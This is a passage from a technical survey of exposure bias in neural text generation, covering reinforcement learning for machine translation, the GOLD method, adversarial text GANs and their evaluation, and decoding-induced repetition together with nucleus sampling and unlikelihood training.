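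A constant reward should have no effect on average. Suppose two tokens have probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1. Drawing the likely one raises its softmax input by 0.1 times the step size, and drawing the other lowers that input by 0.9 times the step size. The average change is 0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9, which is zero. But nine draws in ten produce the small rise, so if training visits the prefix five times, there is a 59 percent chance that the likely token's input only rises. Across many prefixes, most distributions therefore become more peaked, with the tokens that were already probable taking a larger share. Choshen and colleagues call this the peakiness effect. A more peaked distribution makes stray words less likely, so it can raise BLEU without the model learning anything about translation.

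Training with a real reward is limited for the same reason. Under a policy gradient, the model learns a token's reward only when it samples that token. If the best token has a probability of 0.001 and the model samples once at that position in each of 30 passes through the data, the chance that it ever draws the best token is about 3 percent. Meanwhile, rewarding any other token lowers the best token's probability.

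Choshen and colleagues simulated this with 30,715 tokens, starting from the distributions of a real translation model. The reward was 2 for the correct token, 1 for the ten tokens most probable at the start, and 0 for the rest. Within 100,000 steps, the correct token became the most probable only if it started in second place. If it started below fourth place, its probability hardly changed even in a million steps. In the real model, when the correct token was not the most probable, it ranked fourth or lower about half the time.

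This is a problem for the idea that reinforcement learning teaches a model to recover from its mistakes. A model trained on edited text gives almost no probability to breaking off and correcting an error, so it would almost never do so during policy-gradient training, whereas an expert in DAgger could specify that action directly. The same objection applies to early adversarial methods such as SeqGAN, which use a policy gradient with a discriminator's output as the reward.

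Choshen and colleagues also proved that minimum risk training does not maximize the expected reward, because it compares only the sampled candidates with one another. In their three-output example, though, it falls only about 0.002 short of the best possible reward.

Kiegeland and Kreutzer (2021), in *Revisiting the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation*, replied with experiments in two situations. In one, they continued to train a model on the data it had already learned from, the subtitles of recorded talks. In the other, a model trained on different text had to adapt to the subtitles. These are the BLEU scores with a beam of five:

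| Further training | Familiar data | New domain |
|---|---|---|
| None | 34.12 | 20.35 |
| Constant reward | 34.13 | 20.35 |
| BLEU reward | 34.24 | 22.62 |
| BLEU reward minus its running average | 34.40 | 24.53 |
| Minimum risk training | 34.68 | 27.08 |
| Maximum likelihood on the new references | – | 29.38 |

No method helped much on familiar data. In the new domain, the BLEU reward helped a lot, but the constant reward did not help, even though it made the distribution more peaked than any other method did. Peakedness alone therefore cannot explain the gains. Kiegeland and Kreutzer also found that sampling at a higher temperature moved more of the correct tokens out of the lowest ranks, so training can still raise a correct token that starts with a low rank.

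Subtracting a baseline nearly doubled the gain in the new domain, because it allowed training to push the model away from bad samples as well as toward good ones. In Choshen and colleagues' experiment, subtracting a constant that brought the average reward to zero had stopped the learning altogether. This suggests that their gain of 0.4 BLEU was indeed an artifact, but in a setting where the model had little left to learn. Kiegeland and Kreutzer grant that the methods fail from a random start and that their gains vanish when the feedback contains nothing new. The bottom row of the table shows that teacher forcing beat every reward when references were available. Kiegeland and Kreutzer's reward simulated a setting where people rate translations but do not write any.

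The same puzzle appeared later with much larger models. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) reviews experiments in which random rewards raised the score of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model specialized in mathematics, by 21.4 points on a set of 500 problems, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. The Llama and OLMo2 models improved little or got worse. Some researchers think that the training algorithm's limit on the size of each update strengthens habits the Qwen model already had, while others think the model had memorized many of the problems. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) describes further experiments in which random rewards did not reliably help. In *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026), two checkpoints of one OLMo-2 model produced different results after training on the same texts with the same random rewards. What a model has already learned must therefore affect the result,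 separately from which texts happen to earn a reward.

### Hallucinated translations

Methods that bring small gains on familiar data may still help on other data. Wang and Sennrich (2020), in *On Exposure Bias, Hallucination and Domain Shift in Neural Machine Translation*, argued that exposure bias harms translation mainly when the input is unfamiliar. They trained German-English models on medical texts and tested them on law, computing, subtitles and the Koran. Evaluators counted a translation as a hallucination if it was at least partly fluent but unrelated to the source. For example, the maximum-likelihood model wrote "Do not drive or use machines" for a verse that warns against listening to those who deny the truth.

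Hallucinations made up 1 to 2 percent of translations of medical text and 33 to 35 percent of translations of other text. Minimum risk training, again using only medical text, reduced the rate on other text to between 26 and 29 percent. It raised average BLEU on other text from 11.2 to 12.0 in the better pair of models and left BLEU on medical text unchanged.

Wang and Sennrich looked for the cause by measuring the probability of each token in the correct translations and in random medical sentences of the same length. The maximum-likelihood model gave clearly higher probability to the correct translations only for the first few tokens. After that, it gave the irrelevant medical sentences about the same probability, since each word fitted the words before it, so a wrong start was followed by almost no further penalty. Minimum risk training widened the gap at later positions, presumably by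 making the model rely more on the source. When translating medical text, the model favoured the correct opening much more strongly, so it rarely started with the wrong words.

This also helps explain why a wider beam can make translations worse. A wider beam retains more unlikely openings, and a hallucination that is still a candidate after the first few words may end up with the highest total probability. With label smoothing, a common adjustment to the training targets, widening the beam from 1 to 50 raised the share of hallucinations from 27 to 39 percent after maximum-likelihood training and from 24 to 32 percent after minimum risk training.

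The token probabilities are good evidence that a wrong prefix can lead a model to keep generating wrong text. The evidence that training on self-written prefixes reduced the hallucinations is weaker, because minimum risk training also introduces a reward for the whole sentence, and the experiment does not separate the two effects. About four fifths of the hallucinations remained after this training, and Wang and Sennrich claim only that exposure bias is partly responsible for them.

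### GOLD: a reward without self-written prefixes

Pang and He (2020), in *Text Generation by Learning from Demonstrations*, kept the reward and dropped the sampling. Their method, GOLD, learns off-policy, from reference texts alone. An average over the model's texts can in principle come from reference texts if each one counts in proportion to how much more probable it is under the model than in the data. The exact weight is a product over all the tokens so far, which also corrects for the difference in prefixes. Pang and He found that this product made training slow and sensitive to its settings, so they kept only the factor for the current token:

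$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta)\approx\sum_{i}\sum_{t}\pi_\theta\bigl(y^{(i)}_t\mid x^{(i)},y^{(i)}_{<t}\bigr)\,\hat Q^{(i)}_t\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta\bigl(y^{(i)}_t\mid x^{(i)},y^{(i)}_{<t}\bigr)$$

Here y⁽ⁱ⁾ is a reference text and Q̂ is the sum of the rewards for the current token and the next few. In the variant that usually did best, a token's reward is its probability under the original maximum-likelihood model, used as an estimate of how likely a person would be to write that token.

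GOLD's formula is maximum-likelihood training with a weight on each token. Maximum likelihood raises the softmax input of a reference token with probability p by an amount proportional to 1 − p. GOLD multiplies this amount by p and by the reward. Even before the reward is applied, multiplying by p reduces the amount for a token with probability 0.01 from 0.99 to about 0.01, so reference words to which the model gives a very low probability have almost no effect on training.

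GOLD raised BLEU from 14.23 to 16.10 on the task of writing questions about a passage. A policy gradient on BLEU after maximum-likelihood training reached only 14.55. In a test with BART, a stronger pretrained model, people preferred GOLD's questions in 38 percent of cases and the maximum-likelihood model's in 28.5 percent. Perplexity rose from 29 to 158 in the smaller model, because GOLD stops fitting the reference words that are hard for the model to predict. Pang and He accept this for tasks where one good answer is enough, but acknowledge that it may not suit creative writing.

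The same weighting has returned in work on fine-tuning large models. *On the Generalization of SFT* (2025) multiplies the loss on each reference token by the model's own probability for it. *PriFT* (2026) shows that this weighting reinforces itself, as many tokens that start out likely quickly approach a probability of one while many unlikely ones stay near zero. *Rethinking Token Reweighting for SFT* (2026) points out that unlikely reference tokens differ. One may be a typing error and another a fact the model has yet to learn, but a weight based on probability alone treats them the same.

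Pang and He present GOLD as a remedy for exposure bias. Raters scored 736 generated questions, and the maximum-likelihood model's scores fell sharply for questions longer than 14 words, while GOLD's stayed level. When the maximum-likelihood model was given reference prefixes, its loss did not rise at later positions, so Pang and He attribute the fall in scores to prefixes the model wrote itself. Poor quality may also cause length, because repetition makes a question longer.

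Pang and He attribute the result to training on prefixes from the model's own distribution, but their approximation removed that part of the method. GOLD trains only on prefixes from reference texts, so it still uses teacher forcing. A more likely explanation is that GOLD makes fewer mistakes to begin with. When Pang and He drew at random from the 20 most probable tokens instead of always taking the top one, the maximum-likelihood model's BLEU fell from 14.1 to 10.1, while GOLD's fell only from 16.1 to 15.4. In terms of the imitation-learning bound, GOLD lowers the error rate ε without teaching the model to recover from mistakes, which agrees with Huszár's view that the training criterion causes the implausible text.

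A model can therefore write better long texts without training on its own prefixes. Pang and He also tried adding this training, with BLEU or ROUGE-2 as the reward. It raised scores by about 0.3 points for both questions and summaries, whether the model had first been trained with maximum likelihood or with GOLD.

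## Adversarial training of text generators, 2016 to 2019

BLEU and ROUGE score a text by its overlap with a reference, but many kinds of writing have no reference. Two good poems about the moon, for example, may not share a single phrase. A discriminator can score a text without a reference because it learns from a collection of human texts what such texts generally look like. It also seemed a natural remedy for exposure bias, because it scores the model's own texts, errors included, by how much they resemble human writing, which is what researchers wanted from the model. Huszár had suggested adversarial training in 2015 but did not know how to apply it to words. *SeqGAN* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) proposed a way to do so.

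### The objective, and why it does not suit words

Goodfellow and colleagues introduced generative adversarial networks, or GANs, in 2014, and the method soon did well on images. A generator G produces samples, and a discriminator D gives each sample a probability of being real. For texts, with P as the distribution of human writing, the survey *Neural Text Generation* (2018) gives the objective as

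$$\min_\theta\max_\phi\;\mathbb{E}_{s\sim P}\bigl[\log D_\phi(s)\bigr]+\mathbb{E}_{s\sim G_\theta}\bigl[\log\bigl(1-D_\phi(s)\bigr)\bigr]$$

The discriminator's parameters φ change so as to raise the sum, which means giving human texts values near 1 and generated texts values near 0. The generator's parameters θ affect only the second term, and lowering it means writing texts that get high values. For a given generator, the best possible discriminator is

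$$D^*(s)=\frac{P(s)}{P(s)+G(s)}$$

A text that is twice as probable in human writing as under the generator gets 2/3. If the two distributions are identical, every text gets 1/2 and the generator cannot improve. The objective is therefore proper in Huszár's sense, unlike that of scheduled sampling.

An image generator learns from the derivative of the discriminator's output, which shows how to make each pixel slightly brighter or darker so that the image looks more real. Words can't be adjusted slightly in this way, because no token lies a hundredth of the way from "six" to "eight". Sampling adds a second difficulty. A tiny change in the parameters might lower the probability of "six" from 0.120 to 0.119, but the sampled token either stays the same or becomes a different word, so the sampled text has no useful derivative with respect to the parameters.

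de Masson d'Autume, Rosca and colleagues (2019), in *Training Language GANs from Scratch*, describe the two ways around this. A policy gradient needs no derivative of the reward and is correct on average, but it is noisy. The other way is to replace the sampled token with a smooth approximation, such as the whole list of next-token probabilities. This gives a less noisy gradient that is systematically wrong.

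### SeqGAN

Yu and colleagues chose the policy gradient. Their generator is a recurrent network, and their discriminator is a convolutional network that scores only complete texts. Training goes as follows:

1. Train the generator by maximum likelihood on the reference texts.
2. Let it write texts of its own, and train the discriminator to tell them from the reference texts.
3. Have the generator write a text. At each position, let it complete the text so far N times, and average the discriminator's scores for the completions.
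4. Use these averages as the rewards of the individual tokens in a policy-gradient update.
5. After a set number of such updates, collect a fresh batch of generated texts, as many as there are reference texts, and train the discriminator again. Then go back to step 3.

The completions in step 3 are called rollouts. If ỹ⁽ⁿ⁾ is the n-th completion of a text of length T, the reward of the token at position t is

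$$Q_t=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}D_\phi\bigl(y_{1:t},\,\tilde y^{(n)}_{t+1:T}\bigr)$$

Rollouts partly solve the problem that a plain policy gradient gives every token in a text the same weight. Suppose the discriminator gives 0.6 to sentences about eight-legged spiders and 0.2 to sentences about six-legged ones. Since the generator usually writes "eight", completions of "Spiders have" average about 0.55, while completions of "Spiders have six" average 0.2, so "six" gets a low reward and "have" does not. But "legs" also gets 0.2, although it was a good continuation. Rollouts also require much more computation. With 16 per position, one training text of 20 tokens requires 304 further completions.

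Yu and colleagues tested SeqGAN on a synthetic language whose true probabilities they knew. They used a recurrent network with random parameters, the oracle, to generate 10,000 training sequences of 20 tokens each. They scored each trained model by the average negative log probability that the oracle assigned to 100,000 of the model's sequences, so lower is better. Random tokens scored 10.31, maximum likelihood 9.04, scheduled sampling 8.99, policy gradient training with BLEU as the reward 8.95, and SeqGAN 8.74.

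The SeqGAN paper also reports results for models trained on 16,394 four-line classical Chinese poems. Seventy experts judged whether each of 60 poems was written by a person or a machine. They attributed 60 percent of the real poems to a person, 54 percent of SeqGAN's and 42 percent of those from the maximum-likelihood model. This was the most encouraging result of the early work, though it came from only 20 poems per source.

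Training was unstable when the generator was updated many times before the discriminator was retrained, because the discriminator's scores became misleading. Retraining the discriminator after each round of generator training kept training stable.

### Professor Forcing

In *Professor Forcing*, Lamb, Goyal and colleagues (2016) applied a discriminator to a recurrent network's hidden states instead of its text alone. A hidden state is the list of numbers in which the network summarizes the prefix, and it changes with every token. Lamb and colleagues ran the same network on reference prefixes (teacher forcing) and on prefixes it wrote itself (free running). The discriminator received the sequence of hidden states, and in some experiments the outputs too, and had to identify the mode. The generator trained on the usual maximum-likelihood loss plus a term that rewarded it for making its free-running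 states resemble its teacher-forced ones. Because hidden states are continuous, gradients can pass from the discriminator to the generator without a policy gradient.

The two networks still had to stay in balance. Lamb and colleagues passed the discriminator's gradient to the generator only while the discriminator's accuracy was above 75 percent, and stopped training the discriminator whenever its accuracy exceeded 99 percent.

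The hidden states provide direct evidence of a mismatch between training and generation. In a network that generated vocal sounds and had trained only with teacher forcing, the states during teacher forcing and during generation occupied clearly separate regions by the 500th step. Professor Forcing made these regions overlap and reduced the average distance between the two sets of states from 22.8 to 16.4. Lamb and colleagues also report better samples, particularly over long stretches. For handwriting, they trained on sequences of 50 pen movements and then generated sequences of 1,000.

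On text, however, the gain was slight. The network scored 1.48 bits per character with Professor Forcing and 1.50 without it when predicting English one character at a time. It did no better than with teacher forcing when predicting whole words, and training took three times as long. Bits per character, like perplexity, is a poor test of the idea because it measures predictions only from reference prefixes. The small improvement presumably comes from regularization, a general protection against overfitting, as Lamb and colleagues also suggest.

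The method also provides little information about how to continue a faulty prefix correctly. It rewards a network for being in a normal-looking state after "Spiders have six", and a network that continues smoothly to "insects" may be in such a state.

### Mode collapse and the scores that missed it

The oracle test has a flaw that affected several years of research. Yu and colleagues justified their score with Huszár's argument that human judges penalize text that people would be unlikely to write. But the reversed divergence that Huszár recommended has two parts:

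$$D(Q\,\|\,P)=-\mathbb{E}_{x\sim Q}\log P(x)-H(Q)$$

The first part is the oracle score. It leaves out H(Q), the entropy of the model's distribution, which measures how varied the model's output is. A model can therefore get the best possible score by writing the oracle's most probable sequence every time.

GANs are prone to mode collapse, in which the generator produces only a few of the kinds of text in its training data. Suppose people write two sentences, A and B, equally often, and the generator writes A 60 percent of the time. The best discriminator scores A at 0.45 and B at 0.56, which correctly favors B. But as long as the discriminator stays fixed, the generator can keep raising its average score by writing B more often, until it writes only B. Retraining the discriminator would then lower B's score to 0.33 and raise A's to 1. Because the generator no longer samples A, the policy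 gradient cannot reflect A's higher score.

The usual scores for real text did not catch this. Researchers computed BLEU using a whole collection of human texts as the reference, so a model that kept repeating one good sentence would get a perfect score. BLEU does not reliably measure quality either. De Masson d'Autume and colleagues fitted an old-fashioned model, which predicts each word from only the previous four, to a collection of news sentences. Its sentences were very poor, but its BLEU was 20.67, compared with 20.73 for the training data.

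Semeniuta, Severyn and Gelly (2018), in *On Accurate Evaluation of GANs for Language Generation*, simulated mode collapse by removing whole topics, such as fiction, from a set of human sentences. Neither BLEU nor Self-BLEU, a score meant to measure variety by comparing a model's sentences with one another, detected the loss. Human raters also tend to miss mode collapse, because they usually see one sentence at a time and cannot tell that the model writes little else.

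Semeniuta and colleagues recommended two other measures, the Fréchet distance and the reverse language-model score. The Fréchet distance uses a separate network to convert each sentence into a list of numbers, then compares the averages and spread of these numbers in human and generated text. To compute the reverse language-model score, researchers train a new language model on the generated text and test it on human text. The new model will do badly if the generated text lacks variety. Both measures got clearly worse as topics disappeared.

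### Sweeping the temperature

Lowering the temperature of an ordinary language model also trades variety for quality, and it takes much less computation than adversarial training. *Language GANs Falling Short* (Caccia, Larochelle and colleagues, 2018) compared this method with the published results of four GANs on the oracle test. Three of these are RankGAN, which ranks texts against one another instead of labeling them real or fake; LeakGAN, which shows the generator the discriminator's hidden state; and IRL, which learns its reward function by a related method.

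| Model | Oracle score (lower is better) |
|---|---|
| SeqGAN | 8.74 |
| RankGAN | 8.25 |
| LeakGAN | 7.04 |
| IRL | 6.91 |
| Maximum likelihood, temperature 1 | 9.40 |
| Maximum likelihood, temperature 0.4 | 5.50 |
| Maximum likelihood, temperature 0.001 | 4.58 |

The model in the last row has the best score but is useless, because it writes practically the same sequence every time. On the news sentences, a maximum-likelihood model at temperature 0 kept repeating that "the company's shares rose 1.5 percent to 1.81 percent". At temperature 2.0 its grammar broke down, and at 0.7 its sentences were good and varied.

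Caccia and colleagues therefore generated text from each model at a range of temperatures and plotted quality against diversity, which gave each model a curve instead of a single score. Lower is better on both axes, so a model whose curve lies entirely below another's produces better text at any given level of diversity. A GAN whose output distribution had only become more peaked would move along the old curve without improving on it.

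To give adversarial training a fair chance, "Language GANs Falling Short" tested a GAN based on SeqGAN, with six techniques that earlier work had found useful, and tried 300 combinations of settings for each dataset. The maximum-likelihood model got a sixth as many trials. On both the oracle data and the news sentences, it produced higher-quality text than every GAN trained with reinforcement learning at every level of diversity, whether quality and diversity were measured by word overlap or with language models. At a temperature of 0.8, for example, it scored 0.32 on BLEU and 0.41 on Self-BLEU, where lower means more varied. LeakGAN did worse on both, scoring 0.27 and 0.51. Cooperative training matched the maximum-likelihood model on the oracle data but did worse on the news sentences.

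The entropy of the GAN's output dropped sharply as soon as adversarial training began. Choshen and colleagues' constant-reward experiment gives one reason to expect this, because policy gradients tend to make distributions more peaked whatever the reward. Caccia and colleagues leave open whether adversarial training does anything besides lower entropy. They also found that models trained with most of the published code collapsed so badly that they could hardly reproduce the reported results.

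Semeniuta and colleagues reached much the same conclusion without varying the temperature. They trained models on 600,000 short English sentences, tried 100 settings for each method and retrained each method's model seven times with the best settings. These are the results for the ordinary language model and three variants of SeqGAN. The language-model score measures how improbable the sentences are under another language model, and raters scored the sentences' grammar and clarity from 1 to 5.

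| Model | Fréchet distance | Language-model score | Reverse score | Human rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | 0.273 | 28.7 | 80.3 | 3.37 |
| SeqGAN, one reward per text | 0.316 | 27.1 | 94.6 | 3.49 |
| SeqGAN, reward at every token | 0.364 | 37.5 | 80.7 | 3.27 |
| SeqGAN, rollouts | 0.348 | 61.7 | 106.6 | 2.78 |

Lower is better in every column but the last, where human sentences got 4.27. The simplest SeqGAN wrote slightly better but less varied sentences than the language model, though its lead in the human ratings is smaller than the variation between its own training runs. The variant with rollouts, the closest to the original method, did worse than the language model on all four measures. In the search for good settings, the GANs got their best Fréchet distance when the generator's learning rate after pretraining was as low as the search allowed, which amounts to almost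 no adversarial training.

*Evaluating Text GANs as Language Models* (Tevet, Habib and colleagues, 2018) measured how well GANs predict human text. For GANs that output only tokens and no probabilities, it estimated the probabilities from the frequencies of 2,000 tokens sampled at each position. SeqGAN, which does compute probabilities, needed 1.85 bits per character on Wikipedia text after maximum-likelihood pretraining and 1.99 after adversarial training. The best language models of the time needed 1.19. The increase of 0.14 bits per character makes a typical 100-character passage about 16,000 times less probable.

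Tevet and colleagues concede that their measure excludes exposure bias from the comparison, because it always gives the model prefixes from reference text. A generator that had become worse at continuing human text but better at continuing its own would score worse. Their result confirms that adversarial training damaged what the model had learned in pretraining, but it cannot show whether the model also became better at continuing its own text.

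### ScratchGAN

Nearly all of these GANs were first trained with maximum likelihood, and adversarial training then changed them little. De Masson d'Autume and colleagues suspected that this pretraining was limiting the method, so their model, ScratchGAN, uses no maximum-likelihood pretraining. It does use word vectors that another program had learned from other text.

A generator that starts from random parameters writes strings of unrelated words, and a discriminator that judges whole texts would reject them all equally. ScratchGAN's discriminator therefore scores the text after every token. The reward at position t is

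$$r_t=2D_\phi(y_{1:t})-1$$

which runs from −1 to 1. The weight for a token in the policy gradient is the sum of its own reward and later ones, with each further step discounted by a factor γ. This replaces SeqGAN's rollouts at much lower cost. Very large batches, of 512 or 768 texts per update, reduce the noise in the gradient, and several standard techniques keep the discriminator from memorizing the training data. When de Masson d'Autume and colleagues added the ingredients one at a time, batch size made the most difference.

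None of 50 ScratchGAN training runs with different random starts collapsed. Its Fréchet distance on news sentences was 0.015, compared with 0.084 for a similar SeqGAN without pretraining. On a larger collection of sentences from Wikipedia, ScratchGAN did slightly better on this measure than a maximum-likelihood model, but the language-model scores suggested that the maximum-likelihood model's output was more varied.

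The comparison on Fréchet distance favors ScratchGAN, because its developers saved the model every 1,000 steps and kept the version with the best Fréchet distance, but chose the maximum-likelihood model by perplexity. ScratchGAN's perplexity was much worse, at 154 against 42, so on average it gave each reference word little more than a quarter of the probability that the maximum-likelihood model did. Perplexity favors maximum likelihood, but ScratchGAN's samples suggest that the gap was real. One begins "We are pleased for the trust and it was incredible".

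The best value of the discount factor γ for news was 0.23, so a reward three tokens ahead counted for about 1 percent of an immediate one. The news model learned almost nothing about consequences more than a few words ahead, yet it performed nearly as well as maximum-likelihood training. For the Wikipedia sentences the best value was 0.79, and the developers report good results across the whole range from 0 to 1. One would expect a high value to matter if the point of training on self-written text is to learn how an early mistake affects everything after it.

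ScratchGAN showed that adversarial training alone could produce a language model. *Collaborative Training of GANs in Continuous and Discrete Spaces for Text Generation* (2020) describes a model that beat both ScratchGAN and a maximum-likelihood baseline on news sentences. *InitialGAN* (2022) presents what it calls the first language GAN to outperform maximum likelihood without any pretraining.

By then most researchers had abandoned adversarial training for text. The survey *Neural Language Generation* (2020) lists instability, sensitivity to random initialization and a weak signal from the discriminator among the reasons adversarial learning hurts performance. *InitialGAN* adds that these methods are slow on large datasets because they cannot use the Transformer's parallel computation. Researchers returned to discriminators in 2025, with large pretrained models as the generators.

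### Exposure bias after the failure of text GANs

Caccia and colleagues argue that if exposure bias were the main cause of poor text, maximum likelihood should be weakest on long texts, yet it still beat the GANs there. They infer that exposure bias is less of a problem than the difficulties of adversarial training. This is reasonable as a comparison of the two problems. But their "long texts" were single news sentences averaging 27 words and never longer than 50, which leaves little room for errors to accumulate. The best GANs had also hardly moved from their maximum-likelihood starting point, so their failure cannot show how a model that had really learned from its own mistakes would perform.

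Lowering the temperature improves text without training the model on prefixes it wrote itself, as GOLD did, which supports Huszár's view that the training criterion is the problem. But a lower temperature would help whether or not errors accumulate, because a model that makes fewer mistakes also has fewer mistakes to build on.

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Rethinking Exposure Bias In Language Modeling*, tried to test the harm directly. In their "road exam", they gave models the first few words of sentences, taken from either the training data or unseen text, and measured how BLEU changed as this prefix grew longer. All models got worse with longer prefixes, especially unseen ones. Models trained with teacher forcing or scheduled sampling scored higher than GANs on short prefixes but fell steeply. GANs declined less and overtook teacher forcing at longer prefixes. Xu and colleagues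 concluded that a learned critic makes a model more robust.

This is the best evidence from the period for adversarial training, but it has a serious weakness. People wrote the unseen prefixes, so the prefixes contain none of the model's errors. The road exam therefore tests for overfitting, by measuring how well a model continues unfamiliar human text. It also scores only quality and samples from every model at a temperature of 0.5. Caccia and colleagues had already shown that such a comparison can mislead when some models' output distributions are more peaked than others.

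There is also a theoretical reason to doubt that self-written prefixes were the active ingredient. De Masson d'Autume and colleagues repeat a derivation by Che and colleagues from 2017, in which the reward is the ratio of a text's probability in human writing to its probability under the model:

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim P_\theta}\!\left[\frac{P(x)}{P_\theta(x)}\nabla_\theta\log P_\theta(x)\right]=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim P}\bigl[\nabla_\theta\log P_\theta(x)\bigr]$$

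The right-hand side is the gradient of maximum-likelihood training. A perfect discriminator's output, D*, gives the exact ratio of human to model probability as D*/(1 − D*). A sentence with a probability of 0.01 in human writing and 0.001 under the model gets a weight of 10, which compensates for the model sampling it a tenth as often as people write it. A sentence that nobody writes gets a weight of zero.

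Training a model entirely on its own text, with a perfect judge, can give the same update on average as teacher forcing. Anything adversarial training adds must therefore come from a different reward or from how a real discriminator generalizes. De Masson d'Autume and colleagues hoped for the second, suggesting that a discriminator can give useful scores to texts unlike any in the training data, where maximum likelihood provides no guidance.

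Schmidt complained in 2019 that nobody had separated exposure bias from a model's general ability to predict new text. The GAN comparisons did not separate them, because they changed the prefixes, the training criterion and the entropy of the output all at once. Measuring the harm from exposure bias requires holding the model fixed and changing only the prefix. *Exposure Bias versus Self-Recovery* (2019) did this by comparing how a model continues human-written prefixes and prefixes it generated itself, and found little difference. Arora and colleagues, however, later used a different measure and concluded that errors do accumulate.

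## Why models repeat themselves: decoding, data or training, 2019 to 2026

While adversarial training struggled, ordinary maximum-likelihood models grew much larger. In February 2019 OpenAI presented GPT-2, a Transformer trained on 40 gigabytes of web text, whose best samples read much like human articles. The decoder for those samples drew each token at random from the most probable ones. With greedy decoding or beam search, the same model produced degenerate text, which is repetitive, bland or incoherent even though the model predicts human text well. It often repeated one passage in a loop. This looks like the failure that critics of teacher forcing had predicted, because the model goes wrong on its own output and doesn't recover.

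### Loops and the choice of decoder

Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019), in *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, used a GPT-2 model with 762 million parameters to generate 5,000 passages of up to 200 tokens, each continuing the opening of a web document. They counted a passage as repetitive if it ended with at least three copies of the same phrase. They also measured GPT-2's perplexity on each kind of text.

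| Source of the text | Perplexity | Repetitive passages (%) |
|---|---|---|
| People | 12.38 | 0.28 |
| Greedy decoding | 1.50 | 73.66 |
| Beam search, 16 candidates | 1.48 | 28.94 |
| Top-k, k = 40, temperature 0.7 | 3.48 | 8.86 |
| Top-k, k = 40 | 6.88 | 0.78 |
| Plain sampling | 22.73 | 0.22 |
| Top-p, p = 0.95 | 13.13 | 0.36 |

A perplexity of 1.50 means that GPT-2 gave the greedily chosen tokens a typical probability of about two thirds. It gave the tokens that people wrote about 8 percent. So the decoders did not loop because they had failed to find more probable text. (The lower rate for beam search is misleading, because wide beams tend to produce shorter passages.)

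Holtzman and colleagues also found that each copy of a phrase in the prefix raised the probability of another copy. This happened with the vast majority of the phrases they tried, including randomly sampled ones.

Plain sampling avoided loops but often produced nonsense. Given a news item about English-speaking unicorns in the Andes, GPT-2 went on to write about cattle called "Bolivian Cavalleros". Holtzman and colleagues attributed such nonsense to the tail of the distribution, tens of thousands of improbable tokens that together get too much probability. They proposed nucleus sampling, now also called top-p sampling, as a remedy.

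The nucleus, the set of tokens that the decoder keeps, changes size from step to step, whereas k is fixed. In the earlier example, "legs" has a probability of 0.90 after "Spiders have eight". With p at 0.9, the nucleus contains only "legs", but top-k sampling with k at 40 would also keep 39 other tokens, few of which fit. When a sentence could continue in many ways, the nucleus can hold a thousand tokens, and top-k sampling with k at 40 would discard most of them.

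On a score that combines human judgments with a measure of diversity, nucleus sampling got 0.97, plain sampling 0.67 and top-k sampling with k at 40 got 0.19. Top-k with k at 640 got 0.94, so nucleus sampling had only a small advantage over a well-chosen k. In *Closing the Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (2023), Finlayson, Koller and colleagues later proved that discarding tokens below a probability threshold can guarantee that every sampled token has a nonzero probability in the true distribution. This guarantee does not exclude tokens that make a statement false.

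### The most probable text and typical text

Holtzman and colleagues concluded that maximizing probability is the wrong goal for open-ended writing. They conjectured that people avoid stating the obvious, so human text keeps returning to less predictable words. Leo Gao objected in a 2019 blog post, *The Difficulties of Text Generation using Autoregressive Language Models*. Gao argued that an ideal model would assign low probability to bland, repetitive text because people rarely write it, so the model's most probable text would be neither bland nor repetitive. Gao concluded that if GPT-2's most probable text is a loop, the training objective must be at fault.

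A biased coin shows a gap in this argument. Suppose a coin lands heads 60 percent of the time, and a model knows this exactly. The most probable sequence of 100 flips is 100 heads. It is about 11 million times as probable as any particular sequence with 60 heads and 40 tails, because

$$\frac{0.6^{100}}{0.6^{60}\cdot 0.4^{40}}=1.5^{40}\approx 1.1\times 10^{7}$$

Yet the chance of getting 100 heads in 100 tosses of this coin is only about 1 in 10²². About 10²⁸ different sequences have exactly 60 heads, and their combined probability is 8 percent. Greedy decoding of this perfect model produces "heads" forever, even though the model has no exposure bias or any other error.

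Unlike coin flips, each word in English depends on the earlier ones, and a person who has written a sentence twice rarely writes it a third time. Gao may therefore be right that a perfect model of English would not loop. But a loop under greedy decoding does not show that the model's probabilities are wrong. Plain sampling is a better test because it draws from the model's distribution, and with it GPT-2 looped slightly less often than people repeat themselves. This test isn't conclusive either, because plain sampling also draws strange, low-probability tokens that may interrupt loops that would otherwise have formed.

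Holtzman and colleagues suggested that models trained to predict one word at a time will inevitably favor generic language, whatever their size. But by the chain rule of probability, a next-token predictor can represent any distribution over whole texts, including one in which writers avoid stating the obvious.

### Unlikelihood training

Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Text Generation with Unlikelihood Training*, shared Gao's diagnosis and changed the training objective. They trained a Transformer on Wikipedia articles and found that 63 percent of its top predictions were words that had recently appeared in the text, compared with 49 percent of the words people wrote. The coin example weakens this evidence too, because a perfect model's top prediction would be heads every time, although only 60 percent of flips are heads. When they used top-p sampling with p at 0.9 instead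 of taking the top prediction, the share fell to 46 percent, slightly below the human figure.

Their method adds a penalty to the usual loss at each step:

$$\mathcal{L}_t=-\log P_\theta(x_t\mid x_{<t})-\alpha\sum_{c\in C_t}\log\bigl(1-P_\theta(c\mid x_{<t})\bigr)$$

The set C_t contains every token that already occurs in the prefix, except the correct next token, and α sets the strength of the penalty. With α at 1, an earlier token with a probability of 0.01 adds 0.01 to the loss, while one with a probability of 0.9 adds 2.3. If only one token is penalized, the update at this setting lowers its softmax input twice as far as maximum likelihood would.

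This objective is improper in Huszár's sense. Suppose that after some prefix people repeat an earlier word half the time and otherwise write one particular new word. If the model gives the repeated word a probability of q, its average loss with α at 1 is

$$-\tfrac12\log q-\tfrac12\cdot 2\log(1-q)$$

The minimum is at q = 1/3, although the true probability is 1/2, so an ideal learner would repeat words less often than people do. Gao objected more generally that there is no good theoretical reason why a model that repeats itself less would be a better model of the language.

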